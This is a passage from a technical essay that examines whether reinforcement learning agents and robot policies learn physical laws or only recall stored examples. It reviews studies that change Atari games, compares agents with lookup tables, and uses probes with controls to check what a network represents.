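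| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner, flyers held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

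To compare games with different scoring systems, Blüml and colleagues calculate the performance change:

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and R are the scores of the agent and of a random agent in the original game, and M′ and R′ are their scores in the changed game. A PC of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent is now no better than random. For PPO in Pong, if a random agent scores about −20 in both versions, the PC is (5 − 38)/38, or −0.87. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the other algorithms generally lost more.

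There were exceptions. DQN and IMPALA did much better in Star Gunner when the flyers stood still, and the motionless opponent in Pong hardly affected IMPALA. Blüml and colleagues infer that network architecture matters more than the learning algorithm, since IMPALA has a more complex network. But they report in their appendix that the PPO agents also used an IMPALA-style network. If so, architecture alone can't explain why PPO's performance collapsed in Pong and IMPALA's did not.

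In the human comparison, participants each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variation for 15. (The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another.) People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different.

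These results suggest that most of the changes did not make the games harder for people, but they overstate how well people adapt when they first see a change. Participants always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were frozen. A fairer comparison would use only each participant's first attempt at the variation and give half of the participants the variation first.

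### What a failure can mean

The Boxing result shows that the agents depend on colour, but not whether they have learned how the boxers move. A network that no longer recognises its own boxer can't use what it has learned about the game, so a failure after a visual change may come from the part of the network that identifies objects, even if the rest contains a good model of the game.

Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent that receive a description of the objects instead of raw pixels. As expected, changes of colour had little effect on these agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance, so unfamiliar pixels can't account for all of the failures. The best of these agents, SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games.

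Even similar visual changes can give different results. DQN agents collapsed in the recolouring test in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but Blüml and colleagues' DQN agents scored 123 in Breakout with normal bricks and 144 with all the bricks red. The two experiments used different agents and may have used different colours. A single recolouring is too little evidence for a general claim about whether an algorithm depends on how the bricks look.

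In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her joey but can also earn points by punching monkeys. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts, people could reach the joey safely, and their average score in a small test rose from 2,344 to 12,200. The PPO agents' score fell from 1,838 to 0. PPO agents trained on the version without monkeys also scored 0, because they never came across the reward for reaching the joey. The agents' failure shows that they had not learned to rescue the joey, but not that they had misunderstood how ladders or jumps work, since the change removed their usual source of points.

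*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, reports similar drops and is more explicit about what they can mean. The researchers rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in editable code, trained PPO agents on 15 of the originals, and tested the agents on modified versions without further training. Performance fell in most of the modified games, including some that were easier and some where only the objects' appearance had changed.

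They also warn that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation, because some change the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play. They recommend reporting changes in appearance, dynamics and reward separately, and distinguishing easier variants from harder ones. An average over all modifications would be hard to interpret because it would combine Boxing's colour problem with Kangaroo's missing monkeys.

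### A test with physical quantities

The Peng and Zhu experiments bear most directly on claims about physics because they changed physical quantities. Peng and Zhu also applied their method to two problems besides the brachistochrone. In one, the agent had to find how a square plate, clamped at the edges, bends under a load. In the other, it had to find the lowest-energy state of a quantum harmonic oscillator, a particle held in place by a spring-like force. The training works as it does for the brachistochrone, except that the reward depends on energy instead of travel time.

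Six deep Q-networks with the same design were trained for each task. Three learned from a single setting, two from a pair of settings and one from all three. Each agent with more than one setting switched settings between episodes and kept all its experience in one replay buffer.

The settings were very close together. For the brachistochrone, the end points (horizontal distance, drop) were (1.95, 1.25), (2.00, 1.20) and (2.05, 1.15). For the oscillator, mass and frequency were both 1.98, both 2.00 or both 2.02. The plate had three separate tasks, one varying the load, one the size and one the orientation. The table shows how well the agents trained on three settings did far from their training data. R² is averaged over the three directions in which the plate can move.

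| What varied | Training settings close to | Distant tests | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load (10⁻⁵ MPa) | 5 | 3 and 18 | 0.94 and 0.91 |
| Side length (mm) | 140 | 100 and 220 | 0.94 and 0.92 |
| Orientation | 40° | 12° and 78° | 0.91 and 0.91 |

As in the brachistochrone problem, the plate and oscillator agents trained on three settings succeeded over a much wider range than those trained on one. In the brachistochrone and plate problems, this range was also wider than the combined ranges of the three single-setting agents. Success required an R² of at least 0.90. The straight line from which an agent might start falls well short of this, with an R² of about −0.3 against the correct curve for the end point (2.00, 1.20). The agents clearly learned something that carries over to new problems.

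### Whether the mechanics agent has an abstract model

The wide ranges are weaker evidence than they may seem for Peng and Zhu's "as if" claim about an abstract model of the physics.

The agent receives the end point, load or other varying quantity as an input, whereas the predictor in the ball example has to work out gravity from what it observes. The results can therefore show at most that the network uses these numbers well when given them.

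Even this isn't certain, because the evaluation treats the best shape the agent passed through as the agent's answer. A policy that made the curve a little deeper at every step, whatever the end point, might pass close to the fastest curve and then continue far beyond it. The evaluation would count this as a success, although the policy had no rule for when to stop. Scoring the last curve in the series as well would show how much picking the best one improves the results.

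In the task with varying loads, the simulator also scaled the size of the agent's adjustments with the load. An agent that repeated the same moves under a heavier load would therefore bend the plate further, which is roughly what a real plate does. Under large loads, though, a real plate's bending grows more slowly than the load. Part of the success at 18 × 10⁻⁵ MPa may come from how Peng and Zhu designed the actions.

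One test could show whether the network uses the load value it receives. A researcher would keep the real load at 18 in the simulator but give the network the number 5. If the network relies on this number, its moves and the resulting shape should change in a consistent way. If almost nothing changes, the generalisation must come from something other than that input. Peng and Zhu report no such test.

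Their own explanation of the results doesn't require a physical law either. They argue that similar problems have similar optimal value functions, and they express this as

‖Qᵢ* − Qⱼ*‖ ≤ C‖ζᵢ − ζⱼ‖ / (1 − γ)

Here ζᵢ and ζⱼ are the settings of two problems, Qᵢ* and Qⱼ* are the correct action values for each, and C is a constant. The left side is the largest difference between the two sets of values. Training on several nearby settings tends to make the network vary smoothly from one problem to the next, so its solutions remain useful somewhat beyond the training data. Peng and Zhu derive the bound for a smoothed version of the reward, not the positive-or-negative reward the agents received, and present the link to the trained networks as an interpretation. If the interpretation is right, the agents succeed because the solutions change gradually, and a smooth approximation would be enough.

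### What a success can mean

An agent that has learned only a smooth approximation can pass a test far from its training data. Suppose a paddle agent trains with gravity between 9 and 11 m/s² and learns to move to v(1.5 − 0.05g). Within that range, this nearly equals the correct distance, v√(10/g). At half of normal gravity, with the ball at 3 m/s, the agent moves the paddle to 3.75 m and the ball lands at 4.24 m, just within reach. At a quarter of normal gravity, the agent moves the paddle to 4.1 m and the ball lands at 6 m, so the paddle misses it.

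One success outside the training range is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned the correct law. Running a series of tests at increasing distances from that range and plotting the error is more informative. If the agent uses the correct law, the error should stay small as long as it can still read the relevant quantities from its observations. If it uses an approximation, the error should grow with distance from the training data, usually in a pattern the researcher can predict. Peng and Zhu report that accuracy declined gradually towards the edges of the successful range. An approximation would be expected to produce this decline, but a network that represents the law imperfectly might produce it too.

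Scoring the mechanics tests only as pass or fail hides this pattern, because R² values of 0.91 and 0.99 both pass. Counting catches hides it in the same way for the paddle.

### Are these tests fair?

One objection is that such tests are unfair to agents that were not trained for change. The paddle agent trained only at a gravity of 10 m/s², where its rewards did not favour v√(2h/g) over the simpler rule "go to distance v". Its failure at 5 m/s² is therefore unsurprising and does not show a fault in the learning algorithm.

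This is a good defence of the algorithm but not of the claim that the agent has learned the physics. If the training data gave the agent no reason to learn how gravity affects the fall, we have reason to doubt the claim even before testing it. The human comparison doesn't remove the objection either, because people who play Kangaroo for the first time already know about ladders, falling objects and mothers looking for their young, while an Atari agent has only the game. People's success shows that the changed game is playable, but the agent may never have had the information they used.

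The objection does limit what a failed test can refute. An agent trained under constant gravity might represent speed and height correctly but treat gravity as fixed. It would fail when gravity is changed to 5 m/s², even though it has a structured model of how speed and height determine the landing point. Its developers should therefore state which variables their claim covers, and testers should vary those first.

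Training a second agent on the changed game helps check whether the test is fair. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues changed Boxing so that the player could not punch with one of its arms. Scores fell from 90.9 to 1.9 for agents trained on the original game, but agents trained with one arm reached 82.2, so the algorithm could still learn the task. Where the second agent also fails, as in Kangaroo, the first agent's failure is much harder to interpret. This check is now quick for games like these. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

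The fairest test combines values from the agent's training in new ways. For example, training might include a 20 m ledge at normal gravity and a 5 m ledge at half gravity, but never a 20 m ledge at half gravity. In that new combination, a ball leaving the ledge at 2 m/s falls for √(2 × 20/5), or 2.83 seconds, and lands 5.66 m away. An agent might have learned that the higher ledge adds 1 second to the fall from 5 m at normal gravity, and that half gravity adds 0.41 seconds. It would predict a fall of 2.41 seconds, send the paddle to 4.83 m and miss by 0.83 m. An unfamiliar height or gravity couldn't explain the miss, because the agent had trained with both.

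## Comparing the agent with an explicit lookup table

The table policy in the ball example was imaginary, but researchers can build a real one from an agent's training data and have it do the same task. If the table earns the same return and makes the same mistakes as the agent, the agent's success is not evidence that it has learned more than the table contains.

### Building the table

The researcher samples many states from the agent's training and records the action aᵢ that the trained agent chooses in each state sᵢ, rather than the action it took during training, which may have been an early mistake. The researcher also chooses a distance measure d, such as the total pixel-by-pixel difference in brightness between two frames. In a new state s, the *nearest-neighbour policy* finds the stored state sᵢ with the smallest distance d(s, sᵢ) and takes its recorded action aᵢ.

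The researcher compares returns by letting the table play whole episodes, and compares actions by giving the agent and the table the same new states and counting how often they choose the same action. Both comparisons are necessary because the rate of agreement does not determine the return. If the two agree in 98 per cent of states, the chance that they agree on every step of a 100-step episode is only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. One different move can lose a game, although two different moves can also be equally good.

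The new states must come from new episodes, because consecutive frames of one episode are nearly identical. The researcher then groups the new states by distance from the nearest stored state, since a table and a structured model should differ most when that distance is large.

### An invented example

Suppose a game has four actions and the researcher tests three agents on 300 new states, 100 in each distance group. A simulator gives the best action in each state. For simplicity, all three agents have the same lookup table. The numbers are percentages.

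| Distance from stored states | Table correct | Agent A: agrees with table / correct | Agent B: agrees with table / correct | Agent C: agrees with table / correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 95 | 98 / 95 | 93 / 98 | 92 / 92 |
| Middle | 70 | 95 / 68 | 68 / 97 | 56 / 56 |
| Far | 40 | 92 / 39 | 39 / 95 | 25 / 25 |

We learn almost nothing from the near states, because every agent agrees with the table more than 90 per cent of the time there. In the far states, agent A still agrees with the table and is usually wrong, which suggests memorisation. Agent B departs from the table and is usually right, so it must have learned something that extends beyond the stored examples. That could be a structured model or a shortcut that still works in these states. Agent C's choices in the far states are no better than guessing, but its agreement with the table falls much as agent B's does, so agreement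 rates alone could not distinguish an agent that generalises from one that fails.

Shared mistakes are the clearest sign of recall. The table is wrong in 60 of the far states. Agent A makes the same wrong choice in 55 of them and agent B in 1. Agent C does so in 15, the number expected from guessing at random among four actions.

### Robots that replay their demonstrations

The most direct recent use of this comparison concerns *diffusion policies*, neural networks that control robot arms. Such a network starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step, guided by camera images, until a short sequence of movements remains. It learns by imitating human demonstrations and receives no reward. It typically has more than 100 million adjustable numbers but only 50 to 200 demonstrations to learn from. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these networks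 memorise a lookup table and use it to find the training image most similar to the current one, then replay the movements that went with it.

To test this, they trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, with one demonstration at each of 30 positions. They then measured how closely the policy's movements followed a demonstration:

similarity = 1 − (distance from the policy's path to the nearest demonstration) / (distance from that demonstration to the second nearest)

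If the two demonstrations are 10 cm apart and the robot's path is 1 cm from the nearer one, the similarity is 0.9. A perfect replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two demonstrations scores 0.5.

The similarity was close to 1 when the cup stood at a training position. When it stood between training positions, the policy closely followed one of the neighbouring demonstrations rather than blending them. The robot still closely followed a training demonstration when the researchers replaced the fixed camera's picture with one of a cat or a dog, although they expected a policy that generalises to move erratically. Given unfamiliar pictures, the policy seemed to fall back on one or two demonstrations.

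The cups between training positions are better evidence than the cat and dog test. A policy that blends demonstrations in familiar scenes might still fall back on a familiar movement when a camera other than the one on the robot's wrist shows a cat. Blending would be an obvious response to a cup between two known positions, but the policy did not do it.

### The Action Lookup Table

If a diffusion policy is a lookup table, an actual lookup table should be able to replace it. He et al. built one, called the Action Lookup Table (ALT), which finds the stored observation most similar to the current one and replays the movements that followed it. ALT compares observations using an encoder, a network that turns camera images into a short list of numbers. They trained the encoder to give similar numbers to two altered copies of the same observation and different numbers to different observations.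 If the similarity of the best match falls below a set threshold, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar.

They compared ALT with the diffusion policy and with a simpler table that compares raw pixels:

| Policy | Correct demonstration retrieved | Successful grasps by the real robot | Time per decision | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel table | 100% | 63.3% | 0.09 s | not given |
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 100% | 2.65 s | 5.3 GB |
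| ALT | 100% | 100% | 0.009 s | 45.5 MB |

The pixel table retrieved the correct demonstration every time but failed more than a third of the real grasps, so perfect recall on a set of observations does not guarantee success when the robot acts. ALT matched the diffusion policy on both measures using less than 1 per cent of its time and memory. But these success rates are for cups at familiar positions, where replaying a demonstration is enough. They show that a robot can do the task by recall. The evidence that the diffusion policy uses recall comes from the similarity scores.

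He and colleagues also argue that overfitting is necessary for these policies. In one experiment, the loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after about 650 training steps, when the policy still could not reproduce its training movements accurately. However, they measured movement error only on the training demonstrations. To show that further training helps in new situations, they would also need to measure it on the held-out ones.

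He and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments used small datasets and that ALT needed careful tuning. In a workshop version of the paper, they add that ALT will probably not scale well to large datasets. Training on few demonstrations does not always lead to memorisation. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a revised version from 2026, compares three kinds of policy on the same data. The diffusion policy replayed demonstrations, while a policy called ACT blended them but coped poorly with unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, which had already been trained extensively on other data, blended demonstrations and coped with unfamiliar scenes.

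A policy's actions may closely resemble stored ones because two good performances of the same task can look alike. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) controls for this by also comparing fresh actions from the demonstrator with the stored ones. The trained policies often came very close to a stored action, but the fresh actions almost never did, so doing the same task does not fully explain the match. With enough data, even a policy that had memorised strongly reached a low error in new situations, which required it to move away from its stored actions.

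### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The lookup-table comparison also works for reinforcement learning agents, but the finding that diffusion policies memorise may not apply to them. A diffusion policy trains repeatedly on the same few demonstrations, which give it fixed actions to copy. A reinforcement learning agent generates millions of steps itself, and its actions change as it learns, so it has less opportunity to memorise unless the same states recur often.

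In Atari games they often do. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, built an agent that is openly a table. For each state s and action a, it stores the highest return R it has ever obtained after taking that action there:

Q(s, a) ← the larger of Q(s, a) and R

In a familiar state, the agent takes the action with the highest stored return. In a new state, it estimates each action's return by averaging the returns stored for the k most similar states, with k set to 11 for Atari. A stored return never falls, so in a game of chance one lucky result would permanently inflate the agent's estimate. But the Atari games in these experiments had no randomness after the start, and each episode began in one of only thirty states.

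The table learned faster at first than a DQN and two other deep learning methods in all five games tested. Some of the networks later overtook it in Q*bert and River Raid. About 60 per cent of its lookups found an exact match in Q*bert, 50 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, 45 per cent in Space Invaders and 10 per cent in Frostbite and River Raid. Later scores in *Neural Episodic Control* (2017) also varied by game. The table reached 20,609 points in Centipede against 4,401 for a DQN, but the DQN had the highest score of all the methods in Assault.

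A high Atari score, even one reached quickly, is therefore compatible with pure recall. The table also did well in Labyrinth, a set of three-dimensional mazes where fewer than 0.1 per cent of lookups found an exact match. In one maze, the agent had to follow coloured signs to an apple. The table earned a positive average reward within 20 to 30 million frames, while the average reward for A3C, a deep learning method, never rose above zero. Because the table succeeded in states it had never seen, it must have been generalising in some way, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

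### Structure in the distance measure

How a nearest-neighbour policy generalises depends on its distance measure. Suppose a table stores the four training balls, and a new ball leaves a 20 m ledge at 1.4 m/s. It falls for 2 seconds and lands at 2.8 m. If the table compares speeds, the closest match is the ball at 1 m/s, so the paddle moves to 1 m and misses. If an encoder first computes each ball's landing distance, v√(2h/g), and the table compares those distances, the closest match to 2.8 m is 3 m, so the paddle moves to 3 m and catches the ball. Both tables store the same four actions, but the second table's distance measure includes the physics of the fall.

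Blundell and colleagues reduced each frame to 64 numbers using either a random projection, which roughly preserves the differences between pixels, or an encoder trained to compress and reconstruct frames from random play. In Atari the choice made little difference, except in Frostbite, where the encoder did worse. In Labyrinth the encoder did better, and averaging over more neighbours had a significant effect on the final score. They take the Labyrinth results as strong evidence that the encoder's features let the table generalise.

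Measuring the distance between states with the agent's own features can make the test circular. The last hidden layer of a network largely determines its action, so two states with nearly the same activations there will usually lead to the same action. A table built on that layer would match the actions of almost any agent, including one that computes the landing point from the laws of motion.

Using raw pixels avoids this problem but can leave memorisation undetected. Annasamy and Sycara (2018) encountered this difficulty early on in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. They gave a Q-network a memory of 20 keys per action, each paired with a fixed value between −25 and 25. An attention layer uses the current state as its query and outputs the action's predicted return. The keys are learned vectors, not stored states, so the memory only resembles a lookup table. After 10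 million frames, the network scored 6,132 in Ms. Pac-Man, against 2,251 for a standard baseline at the same stage. It also beat published final scores in several of the eight games, though its own scores average the best results from each training run.

When Annasamy and Sycara turned the keys back into pictures, they saw yellow blobs in many different places and suspected memorisation. To check, they chose actions by comparing the current frame with these pictures, pixel by pixel. They wrote that 80 to 90 per cent agreement with the network would suggest memorisation, but the best result was 31 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Yet in their altered versions of Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, the agent repeated its moves from training. The low agreement does not rule out memorisation, because it may reflect blurry pictures or a poor distance measure.

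Whatever the distance measure, a nearest-neighbour policy can only return actions it has stored, and a policy that averages stored actions can't go outside their range. No stored action sends the paddle beyond 4 m, so an agent that moves it further to catch the ball at 6 m/s can't be using either policy. Looking for actions outside the stored range only works when actions are on a continuous scale. In an Atari game the table already contains every button, so researchers have to compare several distance measures instead. They should choose the measures before seeing the results and include at least one that does not come from the agent.

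### What a matching table proves

If a table with a simple distance measure matches the agent's return and makes the same mistakes in states far from those it stores, recall is enough to explain the agent's performance. The agent's developers then need other evidence to claim that it has learned how the task works. The network may still contain a model of the task, because it may represent quantities that did not affect its choices in the test. The match also does not show that the network stores the table literally. Blundell and colleagues calculated that keeping the raw frames for their experiments would take more than 300 gigabytes, so a much smaller network would have to compress the same information.

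If only a table with a learned distance measure matches the agent, researchers need to examine the encoder, because it may contain the structure that the table seems to lack. If no table matches, researchers can reject the tables they tried, but the agent may still rely on a shortcut such as "go to distance v".

Retraining can provide stronger evidence than matching alone. With all four training speeds in the data, the table sends the paddle to 2 m for a ball at 2.2 m/s. If the researcher removes the 2 m/s balls, the nearest stored speed becomes 3 m/s, so the table sends the paddle to 3 m and misses. An agent that recalls the nearest example should also switch to 3 m after retraining without those balls, while one that has learned either the shortcut or the law should still go to 2.2 m.

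## Probing the network for physical quantities

Tests that use changed environments or lookup tables measure an agent's behaviour. Researchers can use a probe to look for the representation itself inthe network. It is easy to get a good probe score, but harder to show that the score reflects the agent's training rather than the probe or the input.

### From episodes to a score

Suppose a paddle agent trained with gravity anywhere between 5 and 15 m/s², and its makers want to know whether it represents gravity.

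1. Freeze the agent and run it on 1,000 balls, each with its own gravity. Draw the speed and the ledge height independently of gravity, so that neither gives gravity away.
2. At a fixed moment, such as the third frame, record the activations z of one layer and the true gravity y.
3. Fit a reader on 800 of the episodes. The usual choice is ridge regression, which predicts ŷ = w·z + b and picks w and b to minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖². The last term penalises large weights, so a reader with hundreds of inputs is less likely to fit noise.
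4. Score the reader on the other 200 episodes:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average gravity in the test episodes. If four test balls have gravities of 6, 8, 12 and 14 and the reader predicts 7, 8, 11 and 14, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average of 10 add up to 40, so R² is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. R² is 0 for a reader that always predicts the average and negative for one that does worse.

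Some researchers use a small neural network as the reader, in case the layer holds the quantity in a nonlinear form. (An "inductive bias probe" is a different method, which tests how a network extrapolates from a small set of new data.)

### Quantities that never varied

The original paddle agent trained only with gravity at 10 m/s², so gravity is a poor target for a probe. On the agent's training data, a probe that always outputs 10 is always correct, and R² is undefined because its denominator is zero.

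The researcher could vary gravity just for the probe, but the result would be hard to interpret. A high score might only mean that the network passes on what the camera shows, since training never rewarded it for distinguishing between values of gravity. A low score wouldn't show that the network lacks the right value, because a network that always uses 10 can store that number in its weights, and a probe reads only activations.

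A probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret when the quantity it predicts varies only together with another. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) reports that linear probes can decode an object's mass from every input stream of every model it studies. The models are robot policies that take images and written instructions. But every object in LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks it uses, has the same density, so mass normally increases with size, and a probe could score well by decoding size. To separate the two, the researchers keep an object's shape fixed and change its mass together with a cue, for example by writing "full carton of milk" in the instruction.

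### Controls

The simplest control is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw observation. If it predicts the quantity as well as the probe fitted to the network's activations, the network fails the "learned" condition set by Li and colleagues. Another control is to fit the probe to the activations of a network with the same architecture but random weights, given the same observations.

Training a probe on arbitrary labels tests how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language model for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them.

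| Reader | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and the linear probe scored 97.2, but the nonlinear probe could also memorise nearly all the random tags. Its score is therefore weaker evidence about the language model than the linear probe's. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also argues that probes need controls, but it criticises the random-tag control because giving each word a fixed random tag creates a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble language.

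The researcher could take 20 values of gravity, assign each an arbitrary number, and see how well the probe learns those numbers. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies this idea to robot policies by training progressively larger probes on both real and shuffled labels. If a larger probe improves as much on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, the improvement comes from the probe's own capacity.

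As with the lookup table, the test data should come from separate episodes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which probes a Sokoban-playing agent for plans, goes further and tests on separate levels. For a physical quantity, a strict test holds out a range of values, for instance by fitting the reader on gravities of 5 to 8 and 12 to 15 and testing it on those in between. A reader that has memorised what each training value looks like should fail this test.

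### A high score that owes little to training

Suppose the gravity probe reaches an R² of 0.90 on the trained network and 0.85 on an untrained one. Training then accounts for only 0.05 of the score.

The untrained network does so well because gravity is easy to get from the picture. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the ball's heights in three frames, Δt apart, then

y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ = −gΔt²

Gravity can be calculated as a weighted sum of a falling ball's heights in three successive frames. If the frames are 0.1 s apart, a ball dropped from the 5 m ledge is at 5, 4.95 and 4.8 m. Weighting these heights by 1, −2 and 1 gives a sum of −0.1 m, and dividing by the square of the time step gives an acceleration of −10 m/s², so g = 10 m/s². A wide layer with random weights mixes the heights but rarely loses the information about them, and a linear probe can undo much of the mixing.

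The extra 0.05 may still be real, since the unexplained share of the variation falls from 15 to 10 per cent. To find out, the researcher would have to compare several trained networks with several random ones. Reporting only the 0.90 would credit the agent with a result that comes mostly from the camera.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a policy that builds molecules step by step. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and the probes for molecular size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained network. The paper therefore does not treat high probe scores as evidence of chemical knowledge.

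A network trained for an unrelated purpose can also serve as the control. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), probes of a network trained on the robot's task located an object to within about 30 mm, and probes of a network trained only to classify photographs did equally well.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

The best-known physical probes of a reinforcement learning agent come from OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The team trained a policy in simulation to turn a cube with a robot hand. The simulator varied the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and many other properties, and widened the ranges as the policy improved. The policy did not receive these values, but its recurrent memory (an LSTM) could accumulate evidence about them.

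The team trained a probe with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict, from the contents of this memory, whether a parameter was above or below average. They tested it in new simulations with newly drawn parameter values. At the first time step, it did little better than guessing, but its accuracy for cube size rose to over 80 per cent as the hand manipulated the cube. With eight size bands instead of two categories, the uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2, which is like narrowing eight equally likely bands to four.

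Accuracy for the mass of the Rubik's Cube stayed between 50 and 60 per cent, which may be no better than guessing. The paper gives an even spread of masses from 0.036 to 0.158 kg and an average of 0.0902 kg. On those figures, always answering "heavier than average" would be right 56 per cent of the time. The team suggests that mass matters less than size for turning a face. In a second task, where the policy tosses a plain block to flip it, the memory held more information about mass.

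The low accuracy at the start shows that the reader depends on what the policy has experienced in that episode, but not that training taught the memory to store cube size. An untrained memory might also retain some trace of size, because a larger cube keeps the fingers further apart. The team compared four policies for the block task, and accuracy for size rose from 68 per cent in the policy with the least varied training to 83 per cent in the one with the most varied. But the policies with more varied training had also trained for longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of training time.

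The team also wiped the policy's memory in the middle of simulated trials. The next flip took longer, and the policy then sped up again. So the policy uses its memory, but because the wipe erased everything, it can't show that cube size was the part that mattered.

*Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters* (Reale and Russell, 2022) reports a similar improvement over the course of an episode. A probe fitted on only 30 labelled episodes recovered gravity, motor strength and payload mass from a recurrent world model's memory. But the model had learned from random actions, so the result concerns a predictor rather than a policy.

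### Two ways to keep time

Elapsed time is a simpler quantity, and the evidence that an agent represents it is stronger. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a task in which two cues flash on a screen between 167 and 1,667 milliseconds apart. The agent then has to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. One agent had an LSTM memory, and the other was *feedforward*, meaning it had no memory of earlier frames.

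The agent with memory performed almost perfectly, including on intervals it had not met in training. Deverett and colleagues summarised its 128 memory units by their first principal component, the direction in which their activity varied most. Activity along this component rose steadily between the cues, fell after the second one, and returned to its starting level once the same time had passed, like a counter that runs up and then down. They computed the component without fitting it to elapsed time, so it could not have memorised the time labels, as a trained probe might.

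The feedforward agent also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately. After the first cue, it moved its gaze along a fixed path, and at the second cue it switched to another path towards the target. It tracked elapsed time by how far its gaze had moved. Its hidden units also varied with the interval, so a probe might well read elapsed time from a network without memory. Fitting the same probe to the screen image would show where the information came from.

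Another of their agents shows a limit of the untrained-network control. Its LSTM kept its random starting weights while the rest of the network learned, yet it performed as well as the agent with a trained LSTM. A random LSTM can evidently retain enough information about the past for later layers to use. If a probe scores about the same on a trained and an untrained network, training did not create the information, but the agent may still rely on it.

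### Mass, drag and stiffness in PokeWorld

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulation called PokeWorld to find out which physical quantities a network learns and why. A robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. The networks are world models trained to predict the next sensor readings. They are not reinforcement learning agents, because they receive no reward and don't choose the finger's actions.

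Each quantity has a different effect. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's speed. Drag reduces a gliding object's speed by the factor e^(−γt), where γ is the drag coefficient, and this factor doesn't depend on mass. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the force peak when the finger hits the object, but it hardly affects the object's motion.

Tan and colleagues first trained a recurrent network to estimate the quantities from the raw sensor data, using the true values as labels. This gave them a reference for how much information the data contains about those quantities. They then fitted linear probes to several world models. The table gives R² for short stretches of data that include contact.

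| Source of the estimate | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data: object's track from the camera | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Raw data: the same plus finger motion and touch | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Model that receives and predicts only vision | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Model that receives all sensors, predicts only vision | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Model that receives vision, predicts vision and touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
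| Model that receives and predicts all sensors | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Adding finger motion and touch made mass much easier to estimate from the raw data and made it possible to estimate stiffness. For drag, the timing of the data mattered more than adding another sensor. The camera alone gave an R² of 0.99 for drag when the object was gliding freely.

Stiffness could be read from the world model that had to predict touch from vision, with a score of 0.43, but not from the one that received touch without having to predict it. Tan and colleagues explain that representing a quantity reduces the training loss only if it changes the predictions, and stiffness barely changes the future images. For a reinforcement learning agent, the corresponding question is whether a quantity changes which action earns more reward.

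The rows for the raw data and the models use different readers, so the discouraging gap between them is not a fair comparison. When Tan and colleagues fitted a linear reader to the raw data from all the sensors, it scored only 0.03 for mass, −0.01 for drag and 0.20 for stiffness. By this fairer comparison, the model that predicts all the sensors made the quantities easier to read.

On recordings from a real robot arm, a probe of an untrained network predicted the current force with an R² of 0.91, slightly above the 0.88 for a model trained to predict all the sensors. The R² was −0.16 for a model that received the same inputs but was trained to predict only vision, so training can also make a quantity harder to read from the network. Force 0.4 seconds ahead is a better target because it is not simply an input, and training raised its R² from 0.38 to 0.47.

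### Recent probes of robot policies

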